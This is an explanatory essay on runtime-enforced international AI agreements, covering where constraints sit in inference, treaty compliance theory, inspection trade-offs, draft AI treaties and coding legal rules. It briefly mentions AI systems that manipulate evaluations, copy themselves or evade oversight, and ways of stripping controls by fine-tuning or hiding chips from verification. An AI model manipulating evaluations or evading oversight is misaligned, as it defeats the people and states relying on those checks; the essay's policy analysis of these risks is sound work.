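# Runtime-enforced international AI agreements compared with written treaties

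## What a runtime-enforced agreement is, and the argument for it

A runtime-enforced agreement is an agreement between states in which software or hardware carries out at least part of the obligations while an artificial intelligence (AI) model is running. Under an ordinary written treaty, states instead rely on laws, officials and the threat of consequences to hold one another to their promises. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several such schemes. The complete schemes are still proposals, though AI companies already sell some of the parts.

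Suppose that states A and B allow their hospitals to use each other's AI services on the condition that nobody processes the medical records of A's patients outside A. If the condition is a treaty clause, both governments promise to uphold it and pass matching laws, and most hospitals and AI companies comply. One day a clerk in A sends patient records to a model running in B. The breach is complete once the model summarises them. A's government may never find out. If it does, perhaps from an audit a year later, it can then complain, claim compensation or suspend the arrangement.

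The same condition can also take the form of a program. The treaty keeps its clause, but every company that serves the hospitals also runs software that reads a label on each record and compares it with the location of the machine that would process it. If the record comes from A and the machine is in B, the server returns an error and the model does not run. A server in B that refuses a record has already received it, so this check can enforce a ban on processing the data abroad but not a ban on sending it abroad. To enforce a ban on sending, the check has to run inside A.

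### Treaties, inference and the path of a request

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Its obligations fall on the states, not directly on companies or machines, and its wording usually reflects this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes halting the development of superintelligent AI, uses the phrase "Each Party shall prohibit and prevent". The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the EU, the UK, the US and several other countries signed in September 2024, is looser. Shankar (2024) pointed out in *The World's First Multilateral AI Treaty* that signatories implement it through whatever "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" they choose to adopt or already have.

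*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that check or compel compliance. A runtime constraint is a technical mechanism that applies a rule through software or hardware while a model is running. It can block a computation, an output or an action. An agreement that uses one still needs a written text and, in most proposals, some kind of institution.

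Inference is running a trained model to produce an output or an action. A model consists mostly of parameters, often billions of numbers, whose values the developer sets during training. Inference happens afterward, each time a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) takes a step. Regulators have so far paid more attention to training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares that threshold with its American and British counterparts and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. Ansari considers this a growing gap. A model can gain ability after training, by reasoning for longer or by using tools in a loop, and developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware.

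A request for inference passes through four layers: the serving software, the cloud platform, the chip and the model. The hospital's request first reaches the serving software, which identifies the customer, applies filters and hands the text to the model. That software runs on a cloud platform, which consists of data centres and the management systems that determine which region handles the request. Inside the data centre, a chip does the model's arithmetic.

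A constraint can apply at any of these points. Developers can train the model to refuse, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a shared specification of model behaviour under which AI systems would not help anyone violate an international agreement. The serving software can withhold an output, or check an agent's next action against permissions written in a formal language (a technique called policy-as-code). A cloud platform can confine a customer's requests to one region, and suitable firmware could prevent a chip from computing without a valid licence.

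The layer at which a constraint is enforced largely determines who can remove it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can strip out controls inside the model, whereas controls on the platform can survive it. But platform controls do not bind anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and runs it on their own machines. The layers also yield different evidence. Ansari found that a cloud provider's regional logs record where the provider admitted and routed a request but not which physical chip ran it, which is a significant gap for a rule about territory.

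### Preventing, detecting and punishing a breach

Writers on this subject use "enforcement" to mean preventing a breach, detecting one that has happened, or punishing one afterwards. Prevention means making the forbidden computation or action fail when someone attempts it. Ansari uses "enforcement" for preventive mechanisms, which intervene in inference and limit what a system can do, whereas international lawyers more often mean punishment.

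A runtime constraint is distinctive because it is meant to prevent violations. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, describes software that travels with an AI agent and, at the moment of decision, allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a human. In one example, a coalition of autonomous military platforms, the software might stop a strike that crosses a jurisdictional boundary. The main argument for blocking is speed. Das (2026), in *EU AI Act & Global AI Laws*, a proposal in the format engineers use to suggest ideas for Internet standards, observes that an agent could reroute a power or water supply before any operator or regulator had time to step in. An audit log can prove afterwards that a rule existed, but not that the machine was unable to break it.

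Inspectors have traditionally done the work of detecting violations. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found in a dataset of inspection arrangements that bilateral treaties rely on the two states inspecting each other 95% of the time, while other agreements create a new inspection body or borrow inspectors from an existing one. Technology can take over this work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "verification-based" agreement in which AI chips help each state show that it is complying. The chips would not block a violation, so the other states would have to retaliate through other channels, perhaps by ceasing to comply themselves. The paper's alternative is an agreement under which the chips apply an international ruleset directly.

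States could also automate punishment, as in an earlier idea called the "smart treaty". Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, considers two hostile states that deposit cryptocurrency in a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. If one attacks the other, the program transfers the attacker's deposit to the victim, but it does not prevent the attack. The program also cannot detect the attack, because it can process only information on the blockchain. Lehmann concludes that the states need a trusted third party to report the breach, and enforcement is then no longer automatic. A constraint on inference is easier to enforce in one respect, because the event it regulates happens inside a computer, but it still depends on outside facts, such as the true origin of a medical record.

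Runtime-enforced agreements have little to do with what lawyers call a self-executing treaty, which is one that domestic courts apply without further legislation. The legal term concerns the powers of courts, and a government can break a self-executing treaty as easily as any other. The two are confused because technical writers have borrowed the word "self-executing". *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on AI agents that would interpret a designated treaty and refuse to breach it, presents the scheme as a "self-executing commitment mechanism", meaning that the agents would comply without a separate decision by their government each time.

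### Three test obligations

Whether a machine can enforce an obligation depends a good deal on the obligation. An export-control condition, a data residency rule and a safety standard are useful test cases because a program would need different information to apply each one.

Export controls are national laws on who may receive sensitive goods and technology, and in the United States they now cover inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for licences to ship certain AI chips to China. To qualify, exporters must state, among other things, that the receiving facility will limit the computing it rents to customers, including for inference, to keep out unauthorised users.

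In November 2026 the agency extended its controls to remote use of chips in other countries. The earlier policy came from a 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of computing capacity, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. At 21,000 units per chip, the ceiling in the January rule, that is more than 570 chips.

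These are the laws of one government, but several states could adopt the same condition by treaty. In its test form, the condition forbids a data centre from supplying more than a set amount of computing to companies from listed countries without a licence. A program would have to determine who the customer is, who owns it, and how much computing it has used across all the sites that serve it.

The hospital clause is a data residency rule, a legal requirement to store or process certain data within a given territory. To apply it, a program needs to know where the data came from and where the machine is.

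A safety standard limits what an AI system may do wherever it runs. The test version forbids any model available across borders from giving substantial help with making a biological weapon. One advantage of such a ban is its stability, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contrasts with the detailed rules of international agreements, which states may revise. But the program has to judge what a request means, and the same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

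### The argument in five premises

There is no world government to enforce treaties, so, as Lehmann puts the standard view, an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing: each party must have its own reasons to keep it. Those reasons can weaken. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of a leading AI power that promises to share the benefits with other states and later becomes so strong that nobody can hold it to its word. Inspection, for its part, can expose military or commercial secrets, and this has undercut arms-control agreements in the past. If AI systems carried the obligation within them, *Treaty-Following AI* argues, states would depend less on one another's continuing good faith and could manage with less intrusive inspection. Stated in full, the argument for runtime enforcement runs as follows:

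1. States can express the obligation in a form that a machine can apply.
2. The constraint sits at a point through which all covered inference passes.
3. The other parties can check that the constraint is running and that no covered inference runs outside it.
4. No party can remove the constraint alone before the others can respond.
5. States will consent to the constraint and go on consenting.

Therefore a runtime-enforced agreement gives its parties an assurance that a written promise cannot.

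The conclusion depends on all five, and they may hold for one obligation but not for another. A constraint that falls short can still be useful. It might stop the careless clerk in the hospital every time, yet give A no evidence of the intentions of B's government. Commercial controls mostly protect a provider from its customers. Between states, the party being restrained may own the data centre and employ the people who run it, which makes it much harder to restrain. Ansari distinguishes four parties who might try to defeat a control, and a state could be any of them: the developer, the deployer who operates the system, the end user and the person who fine-tunes the model.

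Governments have some experience of writing rules that machines can read or execute. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists initiatives that have explored this in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Premise 1 fails if an obligation depends on something that a program cannot reliably establish, such as whether an exporter knew what a buyer intended.

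The requirement that all covered inference pass through the constraint resembles the principle behind Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. If the agreement covered an open-weight model, running that model on a private server without the constraint would make premise 2 false.

Premise 3 requires a state to show that a constraint is running on a machine and that no forbidden inference is running elsewhere. The second is harder to show. Evidence from the machine itself might establish the first. For the second, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that states track new chips into monitored facilities and search for existing chips that someone has hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the uneven burden of proof for such negative claims as a challenge of verification: one secret data centre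 disproves the claim, but no number of clean inspections can prove it. The premise is false if a state can show the others a compliant system while running the forbidden inference on a different one.

Premise 4 can hold even if a state is able to remove the constraint. If removal took six months and the other parties saw it begin, they would have time to negotiate or to lift their own constraints. The premise would fail if a state could switch the constraint off, or quietly replace the software, and get what it wanted before anyone else could react.

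Premise 5, the political premise, is that states consent to the constraint. Signing the agreement is not enough, because states revise their agreements and somebody then has to update the constraint. Each government must therefore accept in advance a procedure for changes it has not yet seen. The premise fails if states refuse to join, or leave once the constraint blocks something they badly want to do. It also conflicts with premise 4, because the harder a constraint is to remove, the more reason a government has to keep it out of its systems.

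## How written treaties secure compliance

A written treaty rarely relies on a promise alone. National laws, reports, inspectors, tribunals and the prospect of retaliation all give states reasons to comply. The argument for runtime enforcement compares it with the promise alone, but runtime constraints would have to improve on all these mechanisms together, or add something to them.

### From national law to sanctions

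Most treaties apply to people through national law. To carry out the clause on medical records, B's parliament makes it an offence to process A's records in B and gives a regulator the power to audit and fine companies. Once the rule is in place, officials tend to keep following it out of habit. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, observe that governments lack the time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, and that an official who advocates an outright breach "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

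A's government still needs to know what is happening in B. The easiest way is to have B report each year on its audits and fines. Because B writes the reports itself, they are weak evidence if its government means to cheat, but they can reveal confusion or a shortage of staff. Inspectors can check for themselves, for example by reading server logs in B's hospitals, but only while B lets them in. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine.

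If A discovers a breach, it can respond in kind and close its own AI services to B's hospitals. Such reciprocity works only where each side values what the other can withdraw. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, which compares several areas of international law, gives trade as the clearest case because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions and each has an interest in the other's performance. A state gains no comparable benefit when another state treats its own citizens well, so human rights treaties rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints. In disarmament, a single state can endanger everyone, so independent inspection is important.

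A breach can also damage B's reputation with states that the breach did not harm, and they may hesitate to sign the next agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a pact between China and the members of NATO in which nobody can switch off anyone else's AI development. Finke expects reputation to be the great powers' main reason for complying, since little else material would bind them. Reputation matters most to a state that gains from trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would still gain from trade with states that lack it.

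The parties often disagree about whether a breach took place. B might argue that a hospital that translated a record did not "process" it. A tribunal or panel can settle the dispute, as in the WTO, where one member can bring a claim against another. If B loses and continues the breach, international law allows A to take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a different obligation to B. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and end once B complies. Sanctions go further and include trade bans, frozen assets and expulsion from an organisation, and states that suffered no injury may join in. Finke also mentions escalation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

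All these responses come after the clerk has sent the record. They can still deter cheating, because a government that expects discovery and retaliation has less to gain from it.

### The dispute over why states comply

International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes largely share his optimism but point out that nobody has supplied evidence for the claim. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption, because it directs attention to the methods practitioners use.

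They find the assumption plausible partly because states cannot be bound without their consent, and so need not join treaties that damage them. Negotiation then brings the text closer to states' interests, and sometimes changes what states take those interests to be. For example, before the United States took a position on the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear it with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. By the time a government signs a treaty, many of the officials who will apply it have helped shape it.

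Chayes and Chayes argue that states commit few breaches through a deliberate decision to cheat. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or staff to carry out its promise, or social and economic conditions have changed beyond its control. The remedies they propose are clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and greater transparency. They regard military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. In their view, a treaty needs only an acceptable level of overall compliance, given the interests it protects.

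Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but argue that, because states choose their treaties, a record of few breaches may mean only that they avoided difficult commitments. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed her district's orchestras. She finds that they make as few mistakes in concert as orchestras in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. However, her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

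Downs and colleagues define the "depth" of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two states, each starting with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its tariffs for a set number of periods. For the treaty to hold, the cheat must lose at least as much from this retaliation as it gains from the breach. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5 percent cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and in their example even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

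The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 percent per period. The general point is harder to dismiss, because Chayes and Chayes themselves attribute compliance partly to states signing treaties that suit them. States' good record under undemanding treaties is therefore poor evidence that they would comply with demanding ones.

Both accounts apply to AI, though to different obligations. Hospitals that already keep their records in the country would lose little under the residency clause, and most breaches would probably come from careless clerks or unclear wording. A software check would be useful there even if B's government could easily remove it. A promise to give up a military advantage is a much deeper commitment. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues implies that such a promise needs either a heavier punishment or a smaller gain from cheating. A constraint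 that blocked the forbidden computation would reduce the gain, but it would have to withstand a government's attempts to remove it.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Parties can comply with a treaty without achieving its purpose. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A team led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto studied outcomes instead of compliance and published its findings in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

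Hoffman's team collected every quantitative evaluation it could find of treaties among more than two countries. The search covered 11 databases and 24,096 records and yielded 224 studies, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties. To put outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour on one scale, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its margin of error.

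Trade and finance treaties had consistently positive effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that a breach will have few consequences for them. Two of the largest beneficial effects on social outcomes came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the studies linked to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

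*Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, also finds a positive average effect on trade, although individual estimates vary widely and some are negative.

Hoffman's team also compared treaty procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement procedures were associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without them, perhaps because a state that loses a concession can withdraw one of its own without waiting for a court.

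This finding isn't direct evidence for runtime constraints, because the team used "enforcement" to mean punishment, such as a fine on a state or its expulsion from a treaty body. None of the treaties made a breach technically impossible. The comparison is also observational, and states that agree to penalties may be more committed from the start, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to demonstrate a benefit.

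Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signature found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force, when the treaty becomes legally binding, found none. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation itself may change behaviour more than the later legal obligation does. Treaties from smaller forums also did better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Such groups may have more in common from the start, or less need to weaken a text to satisfy everyone. Either explanation would be a reason to start an AI agreement with a few states.

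### Why inspection can be too revealing

If secret cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation, it is surprising that transparency provisions show no clear benefit, since inspectors can expose cheating. States could in principle always admit enough inspectors, but they often refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that they refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

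They set this out in a model in which state B may secretly arm and state A tries to find out. Under an agreement, A offers B better terms on the issues they dispute in return for B's restraint. B will refrain from secret arming only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here k is the cost to B of trying to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arms spending and conflict, and so the most A can offer B as a reward. W is B's expected payoff once it has the new weapons, V is its expected payoff after A catches and punishes it, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its attempt is detected. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

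A has to monitor B more closely when B would gain more from cheating. To illustrate, suppose δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, S is 10, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. If successful arming would improve B's position by 60, A must be able to detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts. If it would improve B's position by 90, A must be able to detect at least 78 percent.

This sets a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because if B reveals too much, A may do better by attacking, or by arming to exploit the weaknesses it has discovered, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman find that the two states can always reach a deal when openness exposes nothing useful, however tempting the weapon is.

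Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces for fear of revealing their weakness, while France refused to limit its forces unless Germany's were inspected. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union confined most of their agreements to weapons that each could monitor without the other's help, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases when they would reveal little.

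Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely in period, weapons and states involved. Together the arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, though it does not prove that it prevented arms control everywhere else.

AI has several of the features that, in their account, make monitoring harder. They expect inspection to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian equipment, and more dangerous when other secrets are nearby. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are helping to design a virus or doing harmless work. An inspector with enough access to tell the difference might also see the model's parameters, customers' data or military work. Technical verification is meant to provide the same assurance while exposing less of this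 information.

### Two written instruments on AI

The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on reporting and peaceful dispute settlement to secure compliance, and provides for no inspectors or penalties. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Each party reports on its measures to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about the meaning of the text, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice.

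The convention also excludes the activities over which governments are least likely to trust one another. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities are consistent with international law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Since signatories can rely partly on measures they already have, the convention is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Good compliance with it would be weak evidence that states would keep a promise that required a sacrifice.

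*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how much more a written text can contain. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and any run of more than 10^23 that further trains an existing model. A state would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before they began, hand over the training code and give staff of a new international agency supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Smaller runs would need no approval. The draft avoids arguments over motive by presuming that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

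These limits concern training, but the draft's rules on chips apply to any use, including inference. Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities it had declared to the agency. Inspectors would need to be able to reach any of these facilities, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

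The draft's threshold would leave small clusters of chips unmonitored. Based on the draft's figures, sixteen H100 chips running at their theoretical maximum perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would need two years to reach the level at which the draft bans training runs, but only about 73 days to reach the stricter limit on further training of an existing model. Real systems run well below their maximum, so both would take longer, but a small hidden cluster could eventually exceed the stricter limit. The draft relies on national authorities to notice when anyone buys or assembles the chips.

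The draft's executive council would have 15 members, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each member would have one vote and a majority could order a challenge inspection, so a permanent member could not block an inspection alone as it can block a Security Council resolution. It might still refuse to admit the inspectors. MIRI's later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is closer to the existing balance of power. The United States and China would be the initial members of the council, and the agreement would support each country's own efforts to verify compliance.

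The earlier draft also lets the agency's director-general change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change can stand for 30 days, after which it needs the council's approval. The thresholds written in a treaty can therefore change quickly, but national authorities would still have to put the new ones into effect.

### Enforcing a pact without trust

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development, and two proposals for a US-China agreement soon followed. Both deal more with how AI is developed than with how it is used across borders, but they address the problem that any runtime-enforced agreement would face, which is how to restrain a rival that nobody trusts.

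Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States must therefore be prepared, they argue, to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to encourage a mutual deal. In the framework of Downs and colleagues, the threat makes refusal worse for China. Restricting AI chips would be the obvious way to carry it out.

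China might not believe the threat. By the end of 2025, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the American government was holding back new export controls for fear of upsetting a fragile truce. It had also begun to allow sales of the chips it would need to withhold. According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and later approved a more capable chip. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) adds that China did not want the chips, in which case the threat of losing them would put little pressure on it.

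The November 2026 rule on remote access weakens this objection somewhat. It shows that Washington is still willing to tighten controls, and it would have little purpose if Chinese companies had no interest in renting American chips abroad. But American policy is unsettled. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and called a middle path more likely than either. Throttling also requires a credible promise to lift the restrictions, because China would have no reason to slow down if it expected them to continue whatever it did.

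*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) relies less on threats. Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She argues that the two governments need not agree about privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological disaster. She says they should agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development must slow or pause when those signs appear.

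Wagman's warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing. The brakes would apply before a model had the dangerous ability, while there was still time to act. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that each government finds it rational to comply, though she does not expect verification to be perfect.

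Most of these signs, however, would appear first inside a laboratory, so the government that had to slow down would usually have the best view of the evidence. A foreign government might notice a new data centre or a surge in power use, but it could not see how much research an unreleased model was doing without the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman find states refuse. Wagman recognises part of this difficulty, noting that independent evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, would not by themselves satisfy a rival state. The wording is also vague enough that two governments could disagree about whether the same test results showed "sharp" progress.

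## Turning a legal obligation into a rule a machine can apply

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance which facts decide a case. Whether a hospital has complied with "Process the records of A's patients only in A" depends on where a record comes from and where the machine processing it is. A standard sets a general requirement, such as reasonableness, and someone must judge, usually afterwards, whether the conduct met it. Whether a hospital has complied with "Take reasonable measures to protect patients' records" depends on what it knew, what protection would have cost and what other hospitals were doing at the time. International texts contain both rules, such as the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty, and standards, such as the "appropriate" measures in the Council of Europe's convention.

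A rule is easy to apply, but it covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, because the facts it tests correspond only roughly to what its drafters cared about. A standard can fit cases that nobody foresaw, but the parties have to argue over each one. A conventional program can apply only rules, so someone has to reduce a standard to measurable facts or pass the judgement to a person or an AI model. Premise 1, that states can express the obligation in a form that a machine can apply, therefore depends largely on which facts a program has when a request arrives.

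### The three obligations as conditions

The table sets out the three test obligations as conditions that serving software would check before returning an answer.

| Obligation | Condition for refusing | Facts available to the program | Facts it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency clause | The record comes from A and the machine is outside A | The record's label; the region to which the platform sent the request | Whether the label is true; the origin of unlabelled text |
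| Export condition | The customer belongs to a company from a listed country, its use exceeds the limit and it has no licence | The account holder's details; the computing sold to that account; the licence number | The customer's real owner; what it buys elsewhere; what it does with the output |
| Safety standard | A score or some other measurable quantity crosses a threshold | The text of the request and the answer; the account's earlier requests | The user's purpose, skill and authority |

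The residency test is nearly complete, because only the label remains in doubt if there is reliable evidence of the machine's location, which is a separate problem. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same weak point in tax software, the clearest success so far of "computational law", the practice of writing legal rules as executable code. Tax programs do the arithmetic correctly, and people mostly break the law by misdescribing their affairs before the calculation starts. In the hospital, a doctor who types a patient's history into a chat window creates a record with no label. The program can refuse all unlabelled text or accept all of it, and either policy will sometimes be wrong.

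The export condition depends on facts about people and companies that may be unavailable. A provider can add up the computing it has sold to one account, but a customer can open a second account through a subsidiary or go to another provider. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company had to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The rule was clear, but only refusing all users was sure to satisfy it when nationality couldn't be checked. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

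Export controls can also depend on end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the product, which usually has not happened yet. Aarne and Petrie (2025) study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are proposed tamper-protected processors that would check how an AI chip is used. In *Part III*, they conclude that such a processor could not simply detect malicious use. Searching software for security flaws is the same computation whether the goal is to repair them or exploit them. They add that a trusted third party might supply the context, but it would then have considerable power over what everyone else could compute.

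Under the ban on help for biological weapons, some of the danger is in the text itself, because certain instructions are harmful whoever asks for them. But "substantial help" is still a standard rather than a rule. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, can apply it by scoring each exchange for danger. The alternative is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for safety. Aarne and Petrie suggest several, including a minimum amount of computing used to supervise each deployed model, a pass mark on an agreed test, and a simple detector for particularly risky kinds of biological data. A proxy is easier to check, but a company can satisfy it without achieving its purpose, for example by using the required computing for poor supervision.

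Imperfect proxies can still work. Aarne and Petrie cite the example of the technical threshold that the United States uses to decide which AI chips need an export licence. After officials revised it in October 2023, companies could no longer easily get around it legally, and smuggling became widespread instead. The revised threshold covered the right chips, and enforcing it became harder than defining it.

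### How code represents obligations, exceptions and conflicts

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false, and a command such as "close the door" is neither. The system that Wiles implements, input/output logic, avoids this difficulty by treating a norm as a pair (a, x): if the facts a hold, the legal conclusion x follows. It sorts the pairs into three sets. Obligations and permissions direct behaviour, while "constitutive" norms define the categories that the other two use. A programmer might write the hospital clause like this:

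- Constitutive norm: (a hospital in A created the record, the record belongs to A)
- Obligation: (the record belongs to A, process it only in A)
- Permission: (the patient has agreed to treatment in B, B's hospital may process the record)

Much of the work is writing definitions. DAPRECO, a public collection of coded provisions from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, contains 619 constitutive rules, which define terms, compared with 271 obligations and 76 permissions.

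The program also needs principles for combining norms, and the obvious ones can produce wrong conclusions. In Wiles's example, people have a duty to exercise every day, and those who do so have a duty to eat plenty. A naive program chains the two duties and concludes that everyone should eat plenty, even people who never exercise. In symbols, it goes from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y), where ∧ means "and". Concluding (a, x ∧ y) instead fixes this, because the duty to eat plenty then never appears without the duty to exercise.

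Exceptions are harder. In the hospital example, the obligation and the permission conflict whenever one of A's patients has agreed to treatment in B. A human reader treats the patient's agreement as an exception, but a program returns both conclusions unless someone has ranked them. Some formal systems let a specific norm override a general one. Wiles's implementation has no such priorities and leaves conflicts unresolved, although he notes that real bodies of law conflict routinely. Negotiators could decide that a prohibition always takes precedence. This would be simple and protect the records, but B's doctors could not read the history of a patient they were treating.

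Duties that arise only after a breach are a further difficulty. Logicians illustrate this with two rules: a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, and a cottage with a dog must have both a fence and a warning sign. An owner who keeps a dog has broken the first rule but should still follow the second. A treaty might similarly say that no record may leave A, and that if one does, B must delete it and inform A. Wiles's implementation does not handle this kind of reasoning, but a constraint on real hospitals would have to, because records will sometimes reach B by mistake.

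### Silent errors in machine translation

Writing norms in this form is laborious. One of Wiles's examples is a rule that anyone who is blond or isn't wearing a tie must leave the room. The full formula has to cover every person and every moment, and it treats the wearing of a tie as a separate object. Wiles remarks that no lawyer will ever write it. He therefore tested whether a language model, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, could translate four English sentences into code. He ran the code, told the model when he saw a mistake, and accepted each translation once it looked right. Three of the four accepted translations were wrong, and he noticed the errors only while preparing the 2026 paper.

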